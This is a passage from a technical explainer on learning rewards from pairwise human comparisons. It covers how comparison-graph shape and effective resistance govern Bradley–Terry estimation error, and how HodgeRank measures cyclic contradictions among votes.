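| Complete graph | 45 | 20 | 0.010 | 100 | 0.20 |
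| Star | 9 | 100 | 0.020 | 50 | 0.28 |
| Two groups of five joined by one edge | 21 | 43 | 0.042 | 24 | 0.41 |
| Path | 9 | 100 | 0.090 | 11 | 0.60 |

In the complete graph, only 20 judges compare each pair directly. But each of the eight other responses provides a two-step route worth ten direct votes, so the estimate of the pair's difference is as precise as if 100 judges had compared it. In the star, judges compare one central response with each of the other nine, and any two of those nine are two steps apart. The ends of the path are nine steps apart with no alternative route, so all 900 votes estimate their difference only as precisely as 11 direct votes would.

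The third graph is often called a barbell. Judges compare every pair within each of two groups, but only one pair, the bridge, connects the groups. The bridge has 43 of the 900 votes but contributes 56% of the variance for the worst pair. Differences within a group have a standard error of 0.19, slightly lower than in the complete graph.

If the true reward gap between the worst pair is 0.5, the better response would win 62% of votes. The fit would then rank the two in the wrong order about 0.6% of the time on the complete graph, 4% on the star, 11% on the barbell and 20% on the path. The effect on a policy can be larger, because the policy depends on rewards through $e^{r/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$, an error of 0.20 in a reward difference changes the ratio of two responses' probabilities by a factor of about 7, and an error of 0.60 by a factor of about 400.

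More votes reduce all these errors, but halving the variance takes twice as many votes. For the error on its worst pair to match the complete graph's, the star needs twice as many votes, the barbell 4.2 times as many and the path nine times as many. With 100 responses, the star still needs twice as many, but the barbell needs about 27 times as many and the path 99 times.

### How the error grows with the number of responses

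Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) studied how these differences between graphs grow in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*. Let $d$ be the number of responses and, from here on, $n$ the total number of comparisons. They measured the error as the sum of the squared errors in all $d$ scores and looked for the minimax error, the smallest worst-case error any estimator can achieve. Their results cover a family of models that includes Bradley–Terry and the Thurstone model, which uses a normal curve instead of the logistic one.

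They prove that the maximum-likelihood fit, restricted to scores within a known bound, has an expected squared error of at most a constant times

$$\frac{d}{\lambda_2\,n}.$$

Here $\lambda_2$ is the spectral gap of $L/n$, the Laplacian divided by the number of comparisons, so it depends on how the votes are spread, not how many there are. It measures how strongly the votes constrain the scores in the direction they constrain least. In a barbell, moving the scores in that direction raises them in one group and lowers them in the other, which changes almost none of the score differences between compared items except the one across the bridge.

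For any graph, $\lambda_2$ is at most $2/(d-1)$, because the eigenvalues of $L/n$ sum to 2 and at most $d-1$ of them are positive. The bound is therefore never better than order $d^2/n$, and Shah and colleagues prove that no estimator can achieve a better order on any graph.

| Graph | Order of the minimax squared error |
|---|---|
| Complete, star, constant-degree expander | $d^2/n$ |
| Two-dimensional grid | between $d^2/n$ and $d^3/n$ |
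| Path, cycle, barbell | between $d^3/n$ and $d^4/n$ |

An expander is a graph with few edges per vertex but no bottleneck. Its error has the same order as the complete graph's, although each response is compared with only a fixed number of others, so a graph can be sparse and still have a good shape. Closing a path into a cycle doesn't help much, because each pair of responses is then connected by only two routes. For the path, cycle and barbell, the upper and lower limits on the error differ by a factor of $d$. Shah and colleagues conjecture that the error is proportional to the trace of the pseudoinverse of $L/n$, divided by $n$. The variance formula gives the same dependence for large samples, which for these graphs is of order $d^3/n$, matching the lower limit.

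If judges choose the best of a small fixed number of responses instead of the better of two, the best achievable error is still of order $d^2/n$, and only the constant factor changes.

### Simulations and paid workers

Shah and colleagues tested these predictions with simulated votes from the Thurstone model. They generated the true scores in six ways, including some that were especially hard for a particular graph according to their proofs, and averaged each result over 40 trials. The complete graph and the star had the lowest errors, and the path and barbell had the highest. On the complete graph and the star, the error scaled as $d^2/n$ even with the hardest scores, with a constant no greater than 9.

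They also ran three experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. Workers judged the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs or the distances between American cities. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure the error. In each experiment, they randomly assigned each of 140 workers to one of five graphs: a path, a barbell, a two-dimensional grid, an expander or a complete graph. Each estimation run used the answers of five randomly chosen workers, and the researchers set the noise level of the Thurstone model by threefold cross-validation.

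The complete graph generally did best and the path worst, as the theory predicts. This is useful evidence because real people don't follow the Thurstone model exactly, and the researchers warn that this mismatch can change the results in some cases. However, the experiments mainly support the ordering of the graphs, not the rates at which the error grows with $d$. They also used factual questions, which have the same correct answer for every judge, rather than preferences.

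### A weak link that held-out accuracy can miss

In another theorem by Shah and colleagues, the graph's shape does not affect the order of the minimax error. The theorem weights the squared error in the score difference for each compared pair by that pair's share of the comparisons, instead of counting the errors in all scores equally. The minimax value of this weighted error has order $d/n$ for every connected graph.

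The variance formula explains why. The average variance over all comparisons is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\,4R_{ij}=\frac4n\,\mathrm{tr}(LL^{+})=\frac{4(d-1)}{n},$$

because $LL^{+}$ leaves scores that sum to zero unchanged, and such scores have $d-1$ free dimensions. With ten responses and 900 comparisons, this average is 0.04 on the complete graph, the star, the barbell and the path alike. The root-mean-square error on compared pairs is therefore 0.20 in all four cases, while the error on the worst pair ranges from 0.20 to 0.60.

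Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out from the same collection. If they choose these at random, the pairs have the same distribution as the training pairs, and the test measures roughly the error that doesn't depend on the graph. For near-equal responses, an error of $\delta$ in a reward difference raises the expected log loss by about $\delta^2/8$. The increase on held-out votes is then 0.005 for all four graphs, so this test could not distinguish the path from the complete graph. Held-out accuracy has the same weakness and is even less sensitive, because an error changes it only by reversing the order of a pair.

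The problem gets worse in larger datasets. Suppose 50 answers to a prompt come from an old model and 50 from a new one, and 20 judges compare every pair within each group but only one pair across the groups, for a total of 49,020 votes. A typical difference has a standard error of 0.09 within a group and 0.46 between groups. Nearly all of the error between the two groups comes from the bridge, so a single error shifts all 2,500 differences between old and new answers in the same direction. Yet a random sample of 1,000 held-out votes would contain, on average, only 0.4 votes across the groups.

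A good score on such a test therefore suggests that the reward model will predict well on pairs like those in the training data, but not necessarily on the pairs a policy will choose between. Testing on separate comparisons between the two groups would expose the weak link. This reasoning applies to tabular rewards, and a later section covers neural ones.

### Why resistance is more precise than the spectral gap

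The effective resistance $R_{ij}$ of any pair is at most 2 divided by the spectral gap of $L$. The gap is a single number for the whole graph, so it doesn't show which differences are precise. In the ten-response example, the bound is exact for the worst pairs on the complete graph and the star. But it allows standard errors of up to 0.79 on the barbell and 0.90 on the path, where the largest are 0.41 and 0.60. On a barbell of 100 responses, the bound is 48 times the largest resistance.

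Bounds based on the spectral gap can therefore greatly overstate how many votes are needed. Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo (2021), in *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs*, derived such a bound for the largest error in any single score, which matters more for ranking than the total error over all scores. For the barbell, their general bound guarantees that the error vanishes only when the number of comparisons grows faster than $d^5\log d$, whereas the variance formula suggests that growth somewhat faster than $d^2$ is enough. For trees, which are connected graphs without loops, they proved a separate bound that grows with the square root of the longest chain's length, as the rule for adding variances predicts.

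Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, made resistance the measure of error for a whole graph. In their setting, judges compare the pair on every edge $k$ times. The method takes the observed log odds on each edge and finds the scores whose differences fit them best by least squares. The error measure is the relative error in the vector of strengths $e^{r_i}$, after the best rescaling. When $k$ is large, this error is at most of order

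$$b\sqrt{\frac{\Omega_{\max}}{k}},$$

apart from a factor for the desired confidence. $\Omega_{\max}$ is the largest effective resistance when every edge is a unit resistor, and $b$ is the ratio of the greatest strength to the smallest. They also prove that no method can have a worst-case error below the order of $\sqrt{\Omega_{\text{avg}}/k}$, where $\Omega_{\text{avg}}$ is the average resistance over all pairs. A corresponding upper bound uses the same average with a factor of $b^2$, so the two match in their dependence on the graph.

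With a fixed number of votes per edge, the resulting error bound for a path grows as $\sqrt d$, while an earlier bound by Negahban, Oh and Shah based on a spectral gap grows as $d^2$. For a star, the new bound doesn't grow with $d$, apart from logarithmic factors, while the earlier one grows as $\sqrt d$. Graphs with more edges also use more votes in this comparison.

The theorem requires many votes per edge, but Hendrickx and colleagues found in simulations that the predicted pattern appeared with far fewer. On random graphs with 100 responses, the error fell as $1/\sqrt k$ even for small $k$. With 100 votes per edge, the error levelled off as three-dimensional grids grew, and on two-dimensional grids it grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log d}$, consistent with the resistance of such grids.

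Resistance also explains when comparisons between similar items are enough. Chen considers $d$ items in a row, where judges can compare only items at most $s$ places apart. Getting from one end to the other takes about $d/s$ steps, but about $s^2$ edges run side by side at each step. With one vote per edge, crossing the row therefore adds a resistance of about $d/s^3$, compared with about $1/s$ from each item's own edges. Once $s$ exceeds roughly $\sqrt d$, distant items are almost as easy to compare as neighbours. Arena's leaderboard has 427 models, which makes $\sqrt d$ about 21. This figure is rough because the result ignores constants and logarithms, but it suggests that linking old models to new ones through overlapping generations need not reduce precision much.

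### A separate bound for each pair

In October 2026, Han and colleagues published a bound for the ordinary maximum-likelihood fit that covers every pair at once and allows very uneven graphs. If the range of true rewards stays bounded and the spectral gap is much larger than $(\log d)^2$, then for large $d$, with probability at least $1-1/d^2$,

$$\big|(\hat r_i-\hat r_j)-(r_i-r_j)\big|\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{R_{ij}\log d}+\frac{(\log d)^2}{\lambda_2(L)}.$$

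The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant that depends on the range of rewards. The resistance term depends on the pair and describes the random error from the variance formula, enlarged so that the bound covers all pairs. The spectral-gap term is the same for every pair. It bounds the extra error from treating the curved logistic function as a straight line when deriving the variance formula.

If judges compare each pair at most once and the graph has a large spectral gap, meaning it has no bottlenecks, the resistance term $R_{ij}$ is close to $1/d_i+1/d_j$, where $d_i$ is the number of comparisons that involve $i$. The precision of the estimated difference between two responses then depends almost entirely on how often judges compared each of them with any other response.

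Han and colleagues show that the spectral-gap term can't simply be dropped, using an example they found with the help of the language model GPT-6. Judges compare each of two responses $L_0$ times with each of $d-2$ intermediate responses, and make no other comparisons. The two responses have true scores of $\log 2$ and $-\log 2$, and the intermediate ones have scores of zero. The estimated difference between the two has a standard error of about $3/\sqrt{(d-2)L_0}$ and a bias of about $3/(4L_0)$. Adding more intermediate responses reduces the standard error but not the bias, because each intermediate response still takes part in only $2L_0$ comparisons. With 2,048 responses in total, the bias equals the typical random error when $L_0$ is about 201, and exceeds it when $L_0$ is smaller.

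Bias can make a confidence interval misleading where the estimate is most precise. In one simulation with 8,192 responses, Han and colleagues raised the chance of comparing each of 20 selected responses with any other from 0.8% to 80%. The average error in differences among the 20 fell from 0.34 to 0.039. But the share of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true difference fell substantially, because the intervals had become too narrow to allow for the bias. Intervals for other pairs still contained the true difference about 95% of the time.

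Another simulation shows how slowly the worst error can shrink. With 2,048 responses and about 34 comparisons per response, the largest error among all pairs averaged 4.08. With 16,384 responses and about 96 comparisons per response, it averaged 2.31, still large given that the true scores spanned only about 3. The larger set has 134 million pairs, so its worst error is far from typical, but a procedure that selects the highest-scoring response will tend to find such extremes.

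Han and colleagues also used a real graph of 124,005 matches between 1,076 male tennis players from 1980 to 2024. They fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the results, treated the fitted scores as the truth and simulated the same schedule 1,000 times. The number of matches per player ranged from 21 to 1,503. The standard errors given by effective resistance ranged from 0.095 to 0.638, with nine-tenths between 0.150 and 0.448. For nine selected pairs, including four that never played each other, the 95% intervals contained the true difference in 93.6% to 96.4% of simulations. For these pairs, the error from curvature was at most about a tenth of the standard error, far less than the spectral-gap term would allow. The simulation supports using resistance on an uneven schedule, but it doesn't test whether real matches follow the Bradley–Terry model, because the simulated results were generated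 from that model.

### When the assumptions fail

These bounds hold only if the rewards stay within a limited range. Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error becomes infinite if the true rewards can be arbitrarily large, because a few votes can't distinguish a very high win probability from an even higher one. With a hundred votes on a pair, the standard error of the estimated reward difference is about 1.0 if the win rate is 99%, compared with 0.20 if it is 50%.

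Chen and Li and colleagues partly relax this requirement, because the factors multiplying their main error terms depend on the score gaps between compared responses rather than on the whole range of scores. In a chain of ten responses where each beats the next 73% of the time, the ends are 9 points apart, but no two compared responses are more than 1 point apart.

The approximation also works only when there are enough comparisons. For the single vote between C and D in the original four-response example, the variance formula gives a standard error of 2, although the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. Chen notes that the least-squares method of Hendrickx and colleagues fails even more easily, because it needs finite log odds on every edge. Maximum likelihood can use a unanimous edge if other routes complete a loop of wins. Most RLHF data have one label per pair, which makes every edge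 unanimous, so the least-squares method can't handle them.

How many votes are enough depends on the graph's shape and on the theorem used. For a path, Han and colleagues require the number of votes per edge to grow faster than $d^2(\log d)^2$, while Li and colleagues proved a result for paths that requires only on the order of $d\log d$ votes per edge.

The votes must also be independent. One person's ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, and entering these in the Laplacian as 36 independent votes makes the standard errors too small.

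Finally, the formulas assume that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, and if it is wrong, no number of votes can make up for that. Suppose the win rates in the original triangle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, were the true ones. If 10,000 judges compare A with B and another 10,000 compare B with C, the fit puts A above C by 1.79, with a standard error of 0.03. Direct votes between A and C would put C above A by 0.69, but this conflict can't be detected from the 20,000 votes because none of them compare A with C.

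## How can contradictions in the comparisons be measured?

In the original triangle, the votes on A–B and B–C put A above C by 1.79, but the direct votes on A–C put C above A by 0.69. The gap of 2.48 measures the contradiction. The same calculation works for a loop of any length.

### The cycle condition

Let $\ell_{ij}$ be the edge log odds from $i$ to $j$, so that $\ell_{ji}=-\ell_{ij}$. The cycle sum of a loop through the responses $i_1, i_2, \dots, i_K$ and back to $i_1$ is

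$$\ell_{i_1i_2}+\ell_{i_2i_3}+\dots+\ell_{i_Ki_1}.$$

On a connected comparison graph, scores can reproduce all the edge log odds exactly if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) uses this condition to test whether any reward can explain a set of votes.

In one half of the proof, we assume that $\ell_{ij}=r_i-r_j$ on every edge. The cycle sum is then $(r_{i_1}-r_{i_2})+(r_{i_2}-r_{i_3})+\dots+(r_{i_K}-r_{i_1})$. Each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is zero.

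For the other half, suppose every cycle sum is zero. Set $r_A=0$ for some response A. For any other response $i$, follow a chain of comparisons from $i$ to A and let $r_i$ be the sum of the log odds along it. Every chain from $i$ to A gives the same sum. Going from $i$ to A along one chain and back along another makes a closed route, whose sum is the difference between the two chains' sums. That difference is zero because a closed route consists of cycles, which sum to zero, and edges crossed once in each direction, which cancel. For any compared pair $i$ and $j$, one chain from $i$ to A goes first to $j$ and then follows $j$'s chain, so $r_i=\ell_{ij}+r_j$, and the difference in scores equals the log odds. The only free choice was $r_A$, so the scores are unique up to an additive constant.

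### Contradictions without a majority cycle

The original triangle is a majority cycle, in which the majority preferences run in a loop. Such a cycle always breaks the cycle condition, because every term in the cycle sum is positive. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example in which each response beats the next two-thirds of the time, so the cycle sum is $3\log 2$, or 2.08. Three judges can produce these win rates even if each is consistent. If their rankings are A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox, which dates from the eighteenth century.

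The condition can also fail without a majority cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time. The order A, B, C agrees with every majority. But scores that fit the first two results imply that A beats C at odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or 69% of the time, rather than the observed 60%. The cycle sum is 0.41, so no set of scores fits all three results.

Contradictions of this second kind also matter, because the policy depends on the gaps between scores. They can arise even if all judges agree on the true reward. Xing considers judges who notice the difference between two responses more easily in some pairs than in others. The log odds for each pair equal the true difference in reward multiplied by a factor specific to that pair, so they generally don't sum to zero around a cycle.

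### The closest scores

When no scores fit exactly, one can look for the scores that come closest. Hirani, Kalyanaraman and Watts (2010), in *Least Squares Ranking on Graphs*, trace this idea to Leake, who used it in 1976 to rank football teams. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, added an analysis of what the scores fail to fit, and the method became known as HodgeRank. It chooses the scores that minimise

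$$\sum_{\{i,j\}} w_{ij}\,\big(r_i-r_j-\ell_{ij}\big)^2,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of votes on the pair. (Jiang and colleagues mostly use the opposite sign for differences of scores.) The sum is smallest where its slope is zero, which gives the linear equations

$$L\,r=B^{\top}W\ell,$$

with the same Laplacian $L$ and incidence matrix $B$ as before.

The solution splits the log odds into a gradient part $Br$, which the scores reproduce, and a cyclic part $\ell^{\text{cyc}}=\ell-Br$. Rearranging the equations gives $B^{\top}W\ell^{\text{cyc}}=0$. At every response, the weighted residuals therefore balance: if a response does better than its score predicts against some opponents, it does worse against others. It also follows that $(Bs)^{\top}W\ell^{\text{cyc}}=0$ for any scores $s$ at all, so the two parts are orthogonal and their squared sizes add up:

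$$\|\ell\|_W^2=\|Br\|_W^2+\|\ell^{\text{cyc}}\|_W^2,\qquad \|x\|_W^2=\sum_{\{i,j\}} w_{ij}x_{ij}^2.$$

Jiang and colleagues call the fraction $\|\ell^{\text{cyc}}\|_W^2/\|\ell\|_W^2$ the cyclicity ratio. It is 0 if some set of scores fits the log odds exactly and 1 if the best-fitting scores are all equal.

In an example with three responses, the log odds are 2 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0 for A over C. Every pair has the same number of votes, so each response's score is the sum of its log odds against the others, divided by three. A scores (2 + 0)/3 = 2/3, B scores (−2 + 1)/3 = −1/3 and C scores (−1 + 0)/3 = −1/3. The table follows the loop from A to B to C and back to A.

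| Step | Log odds | Gradient part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B to C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C to A | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Sum | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum of squares | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The cyclic part spreads the cycle sum of 3 evenly around the loop and accounts for 3/5 of the squared total. B and C get equal scores, although 73% of judges prefer B. The scores also predict that A beats C 73% of the time, although the votes on that pair are evenly split.

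When edges have unequal numbers of votes, the correction is larger on those with fewer votes. In the triangle from the original eleven votes, the cycle sum is log 12, or 2.48. The cyclic part is 0.68 on the edge with four votes and 0.90 on each edge with three. The fitted scores are 0.21 for A, 0 for C and −0.21 for B, and the cyclicity ratio is 87%.

Jiang and colleagues describe the size of the residual as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. It needs careful interpretation when votes are few, because random error also produces a residual. If the three responses were equally good, the cycle sum would have a variance of about 4(1/4 + 1/3 + 1/3) = 3.7 and a standard deviation of 1.9. The observed sum of 2.48 is only 1.3 standard deviations from zero, so the ratio of 87% is weak evidence of a real contradiction. With a thousand times as many votes and the same win rates, the ratio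 would still be 87%, but the cycle sum would be 41 standard deviations from zero.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds such a split into the preference model itself by adding a cyclic component to an ordinary Bradley–Terry score.

### Triangles and larger loops

Jiang and colleagues divide the cyclic part further into a curl part, made from triangles, and a harmonic part that triangles can't account for. The names come from vector calculus, where the Helmholtz decomposition splits a field, such as fluid flow, in a similar way. Hodge theory generalises that result.

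To compute the split, let $C$ be a matrix with one row for each triangle in the comparison graph and one column for each edge. Its entries are +1, −1 or 0, chosen so that $C\ell$ lists the cycle sums of all triangles. Differences of scores sum to zero around every triangle, so $CB=0$. The full decomposition is

$$\ell=Br+W^{-1}C^{\top}\varphi+h.$$

The vector $\varphi$ gives each triangle a strength. Each triangle adds its strength to its three edges, with a sign for direction. Dividing by the number of votes on each edge makes the corrections larger on less certain edges. A second least-squares problem finds the strengths that best fit the cyclic part. The remainder $h$ is the harmonic part. It sums to zero around every triangle, and its weighted sum is zero at every response (Osting, Xiong and colleagues, 2015, *Analysis of Crowdsourced Sampling Strategies for HodgeRank with Sparse Random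 Graphs*).

The three parts are orthogonal to one another. The weighted product of the gradient and curl parts is $(Br)^{\top}W\,W^{-1}C^{\top}\varphi=r^{\top}(CB)^{\top}\varphi=0$. The weighted product of the harmonic and curl parts is $h^{\top}C^{\top}\varphi=(Ch)^{\top}\varphi=0$. The harmonic part is orthogonal to the gradient part because its weighted sum at every response is zero.

A loop of four responses shows the difference between the curl and harmonic parts. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with log odds of 1 and the same number of votes, and nobody compares A with C or B with D. Every response has one win and one equally large loss, so the best scores are all zero and so is the gradient part. The graph has no triangles, so the curl part is also zero, and the whole pattern, whose log odds sum to 4 around the loop, is harmonic.

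Now suppose that judges also compare A with C and split evenly, which gives the diagonal log odds of 0. The best scores are still zero and the four original residuals are the same as before. But the diagonal divides the loop into two triangles:

$$\underbrace{\ell_{AB}+\ell_{BC}+\ell_{CA}}_{1+1+0}+\underbrace{\ell_{AC}+\ell_{CD}+\ell_{DA}}_{0+1+1}=4.$$

The two triangular loops, each of strength 1, run along the diagonal in opposite directions, so the diagonal cancels and their sum is the original pattern. That pattern is now entirely curl, and its harmonic part is zero. The judges' preferences haven't changed, but the added comparison makes it possible to describe the contradiction with triangles.

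The diagonal also helps to locate the contradiction. If the log odds from A to C are $a$, triangles A–B–C and A–C–D have cycle sums of $2-a$ and $2+a$, which always add to 4. With $a=2$, A–B–C is consistent and the contradiction is entirely in A–C–D. Someone checking for labelling mistakes would then start with the votes on that triangle.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that a large curl part and a small harmonic part indicate a ranking that is reliable on a coarse scale but not on a fine one. For example, food critics might contradict one another about hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and also about caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all prefer the second group to the first. Their votes would fit this pattern, but votes can also fit it when the coarse ranking is unreliable. If judges compare every pair, any loop longer than a triangle divides into triangles, so the harmonic part is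 always zero, even when the worst contradictions involve the best and worst responses. Finding out which parts of a ranking are doubtful requires examining individual triangles.

### What a sparse graph hides

A comparison graph with $n$ responses, $m$ compared pairs and $c$ components has

$$m-n+c$$

independent loops. To see why, start with no comparisons and add the pairs one at a time. Each pair either joins two components or connects two responses that a chain already links. Going from $n$ separate responses to $c$ components takes $n-c$ pairs of the first kind. Every other pair closes a new loop, and all other loops are combinations of these. The count is also the number of dimensions left for the cyclic part, because scores can reproduce any values on the first $n-c$ pairs.

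For one of his datasets, Xing took votes from the Chatbot Arena leaderboard (now called Arena) and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 votes that weren't ties. The table compares the largest connected part of the graph of these pairs with some of the designs from earlier sections.

| Comparisons | Responses | Pairs | Components | Independent loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair for each of 1,000 prompts | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
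| One favourite out of four | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Star or path of ten | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Barbell of ten | 10 | 21 | 1 | 12 |
| Every pair among nine | 9 | 36 | 1 | 28 |
| Xing's selection of Arena votes | 32 | 74 | 1 | 43 |

The graphs in the first three rows have no loops, so their measured inconsistency is always zero, whether or not the judges are consistent. For example, the triangle with log odds 2, 1 and 0 is inconsistent, but leaving out any one of its pairs turns it into a tree, whose measured inconsistency is zero.

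| Pair left out | Ranking from the other two pairs | Predicted result of the missing pair | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–C | A, then B, then C | A wins 95% | A wins 50% |
| A–B | B, then A and C tied | A wins 27% | A wins 88% |
| B–C | A and C tied, then B | B wins 12% | B wins 73% |

Each of the three trees fits its own votes with no residual, yet they give three different rankings.

A graph with many loops can also have an edge where no contradiction can be detected. In the barbell, no loop contains the bridge between the two groups, so the fit always reproduces the bridge's log odds exactly. A contradiction between the groups can show up only if judges compare a second pair with one member in each group.

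The number of loops also affects what counts as a high cyclicity ratio. If all responses are equally good and the log odds contain only random error, the error spreads evenly over all $m$ dimensions, so the expected ratio is about $(m-n+c)/m$. For ten responses, that is 0 on a star, 57% on the barbell and 80% on the complete graph, so ratios from different graphs cannot be compared directly. The size of the residual has a simpler baseline, because random error adds about 4 to $\|\ell^{\text{cyc}}\|_W^2$ per independent loop when responses are nearly equal. Xing instead simulates votes from the fitted Bradley–Terry model, with the same number of votes on each pair, and checks whether the real ratio is larger than the simulated ones. A later section covers the results of this and other tests on real judgments.

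The harmonic part can exist only if some loops in the graph don't divide into triangles. Suppose the graph includes each pair of $n$ responses independently with probability $p$. Kahle proved in *Topology of random clique complexes* that such loops almost always exist for large $n$ if $p$ lies well between $1/n$ and $1/\sqrt n$. Ababneh and Kahle (2022) restate a later result in *Maximal persistence in random clique complexes* that such loops almost never exist once $p$ exceeds about $\sqrt{1.5\log n/n}$.

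For Arena's 427 models, $1/n$ corresponds to about 210 random pairs, $1/\sqrt n$ to about 4,400 and the upper threshold to about 13,300. A random graph of this size becomes connected at around 1,300 pairs, so there is a wide range in which it has enough pairs to rank all the models but still has loops that triangles can't fill. Osting and colleagues put the number of random pairs needed on the order of $n\log n$ for a ranking and $n^{3/2}$ to remove the harmonic part. Real leaderboards don't choose pairs at random, so these numbers give only a rough scale.

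Jiang and colleagues cite Kahle's theorem to argue that harmonic parts are very unlikely, but they print the range as $1/n^2$ to $1/n$, which is too low. With the correct range, we should expect harmonic parts in many sparse graphs. The error doesn't affect their own example, a graph of films that Netflix customers had rated. Although about 99% of the possible ratings were missing, only 0.22% of the pairs of films lacked a comparison, because customers rated 209 films on average and each set of 209 ratings provides comparisons for 21,736 pairs.

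### Edge values from a few votes

Least squares needs finite edge values even for unanimous pairs, so Xing smooths the log odds by adding half a vote to each side:

$$\ell_{ij}=\log\frac{y_{ij}+\tfrac12}{w_{ij}-y_{ij}+\tfrac12},$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the number of votes for $i$. A single vote then gives log odds of 1.10, five votes out of five give 2.40, and three out of four give 0.85 instead of 1.10.

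Jiang and colleagues list the log odds as one of four possible edge values. Another is the win-rate difference, the share of judges who prefer $i$ minus the share who prefer $j$. It always lies between −1 and 1, so it needs no smoothing. When judges rate each response separately, the edge value can also be the average difference between their ratings or between the logarithms of their ratings.

The choice between log odds and win-rate differences affects what counts as a contradiction. If three responses follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their log odds have a cycle sum of zero. Their win-rate differences are 0.46, 0.46 and 0.76, which give a cycle sum of 0.16 and a cyclicity ratio of 0.9%. With scores of 8, 4 and 0, the ratio rises to 10%, although there is still no contradiction under the model.

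Very small numbers of votes cause a similar problem for smoothed log odds. Suppose one person ranks $K$ responses and the ranking supplies one vote for each pair. Every edge then has the same value, 1.10, whether the two responses are next to each other in the ranking or at opposite ends. Differences of scores can't match that pattern, because the gap between first and last has to equal the sum of all the gaps in between. Working through the least-squares solution gives a cyclicity ratio of

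$$\frac{K-2}{3K},$$

or 11% for three responses, 17% for four and 26% for nine. A ranking has no contradictions, so this residual comes entirely from the way the method assigns edge values.

Counting majority cycles is safer when each pair has only one vote. If each edge has the value +1 or −1, the cycle sum of a triangle is 3 or −3 when its votes form a cycle and 1 or −1 when they don't. On a complete graph, Kendall and Smith's 1940 formula gives the number of cyclic triangles from each response's wins and losses alone.

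None of these measures counts disagreement between judges about the same pair as a contradiction. If half the judges prefer A and half prefer B, the edge value is zero, the same as if every judge were indifferent. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) extends the method to graphs that keep workers' conflicting votes on a pair as separate edges, which could help model differences between workers.

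### The Borda count and Kemeny's ranking

When judges compare every pair equally often, HodgeRank reduces to a formula that needs no equation solving:

$$r_i=\frac1n\sum_j \ell_{ij}.$$

The triangle above used this shortcut. With win-rate differences as edge values, the formula ranks responses by their average win rate. This gives the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule in which, with four candidates, a voter's first choice gets three points, the second two, the third one and the last none. HodgeRank extends the Borda count to incomplete data. On an incomplete graph, a plain average win rate would favour a response that faced weak opponents, whereas the least-squares scores take the opponents' strength into account. The next section covers a link between Bradley–Terry training and the Borda count.

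Kemeny proposed a different rule in 1959, which chooses the order that contradicts the fewest votes. Kemeny's rule and HodgeRank can produce different winners. Suppose 100 judges compare each pair. A beats B and C by 55 votes to 45 each, and B beats C by 95 to 5. The order A, B, C contradicts 45 + 45 + 5 = 95 votes and the order B, A, C contradicts 105, so Kemeny's rule puts A first. HodgeRank with win-rate differences puts B first, with a score of 0.27 to A's 0.07, because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

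Kemeny's rule always ranks a response first if it wins a majority against every other response, but the Borda count doesn't always do so. Jiang and colleagues cite a theorem by Saari and Merlin that, for complete rankings, each rule's top response must rank above its bottom response under the other rule, but the two orders can otherwise differ in any way. For training a policy, HodgeRank has the advantage of giving the gaps between responses as well as their order.

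Minimizing the sum of squares is also much easier than applying Kemeny's rule. The sum is smooth and bowl-shaped, so its minimum is the solution of $n$ linear equations. Solving them takes on the order of $n^3$ steps, or about 78 million for 427 models, which is trivial for a computer. Kemeny's rule has no slope to guide the search, because the number of contradicted votes changes only when two responses swap places. There are $n!$ possible orders, a number with 940 digits for 427 models. Finding the best order is equivalent to removing all loops from a directed graph by reversing a set of arrows with the smallest total weight. This problem is NP-hard, and no known method is guaranteed to solve it in a time that grows only as a power of $n$.

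This matters for leaderboards but hardly for the small sets that RLHF labellers see, since a computer can quickly check all 362,880 orders of nine responses. HodgeRank's scores and total residual are easy to compute, but Jiang and colleagues estimate that separating the curl part from the harmonic part can take on the order of $n^9$ steps on a dense graph, because there may be about $n^3/6$ triangles.

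### Currencies, universities and films

Jiang and colleagues tried the method on three datasets, one of which was a table of exchange rates between seven currencies from 6 November 2007. They used the logarithm of each exchange rate as an edge value, so a nonzero cycle sum would mean that a trader could profit by exchanging money around a loop. Every cycle sum was zero up to rounding. For example, a dollar bought 114.67 yen whether it was exchanged directly or through euros. The rates came from an online currency converter, which may well have calculated them from a common base. If so, the result only confirms that the method works on data that are consistent by construction.

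Another dataset contained the web links between 107 British universities. The researchers used HodgeRank to approximate PageRank, Google's method of ranking pages by their links. The two methods ordered 7.1% of the pairs differently when edge values were based on a single step from one site to another, and 0.3% when they were based on two steps. This supports HodgeRank as a fast approximation of PageRank, but the paper doesn't report how cyclic the links were.

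The film example is the only one of the three based on human preferences. The researchers chose six films that had received Netflix ratings in each of 74 months and whose average ratings had drifted up or down over time. They compared two films only when the same customer had rated both in the same month. They used scores from MRQE, a directory of film reviews, as a reference.

| Edge value | Cyclicity ratio | Pairs out of 15 ordered differently from MRQE |
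|---|---|---|
| Average difference in ratings | 0.77 | 2 |
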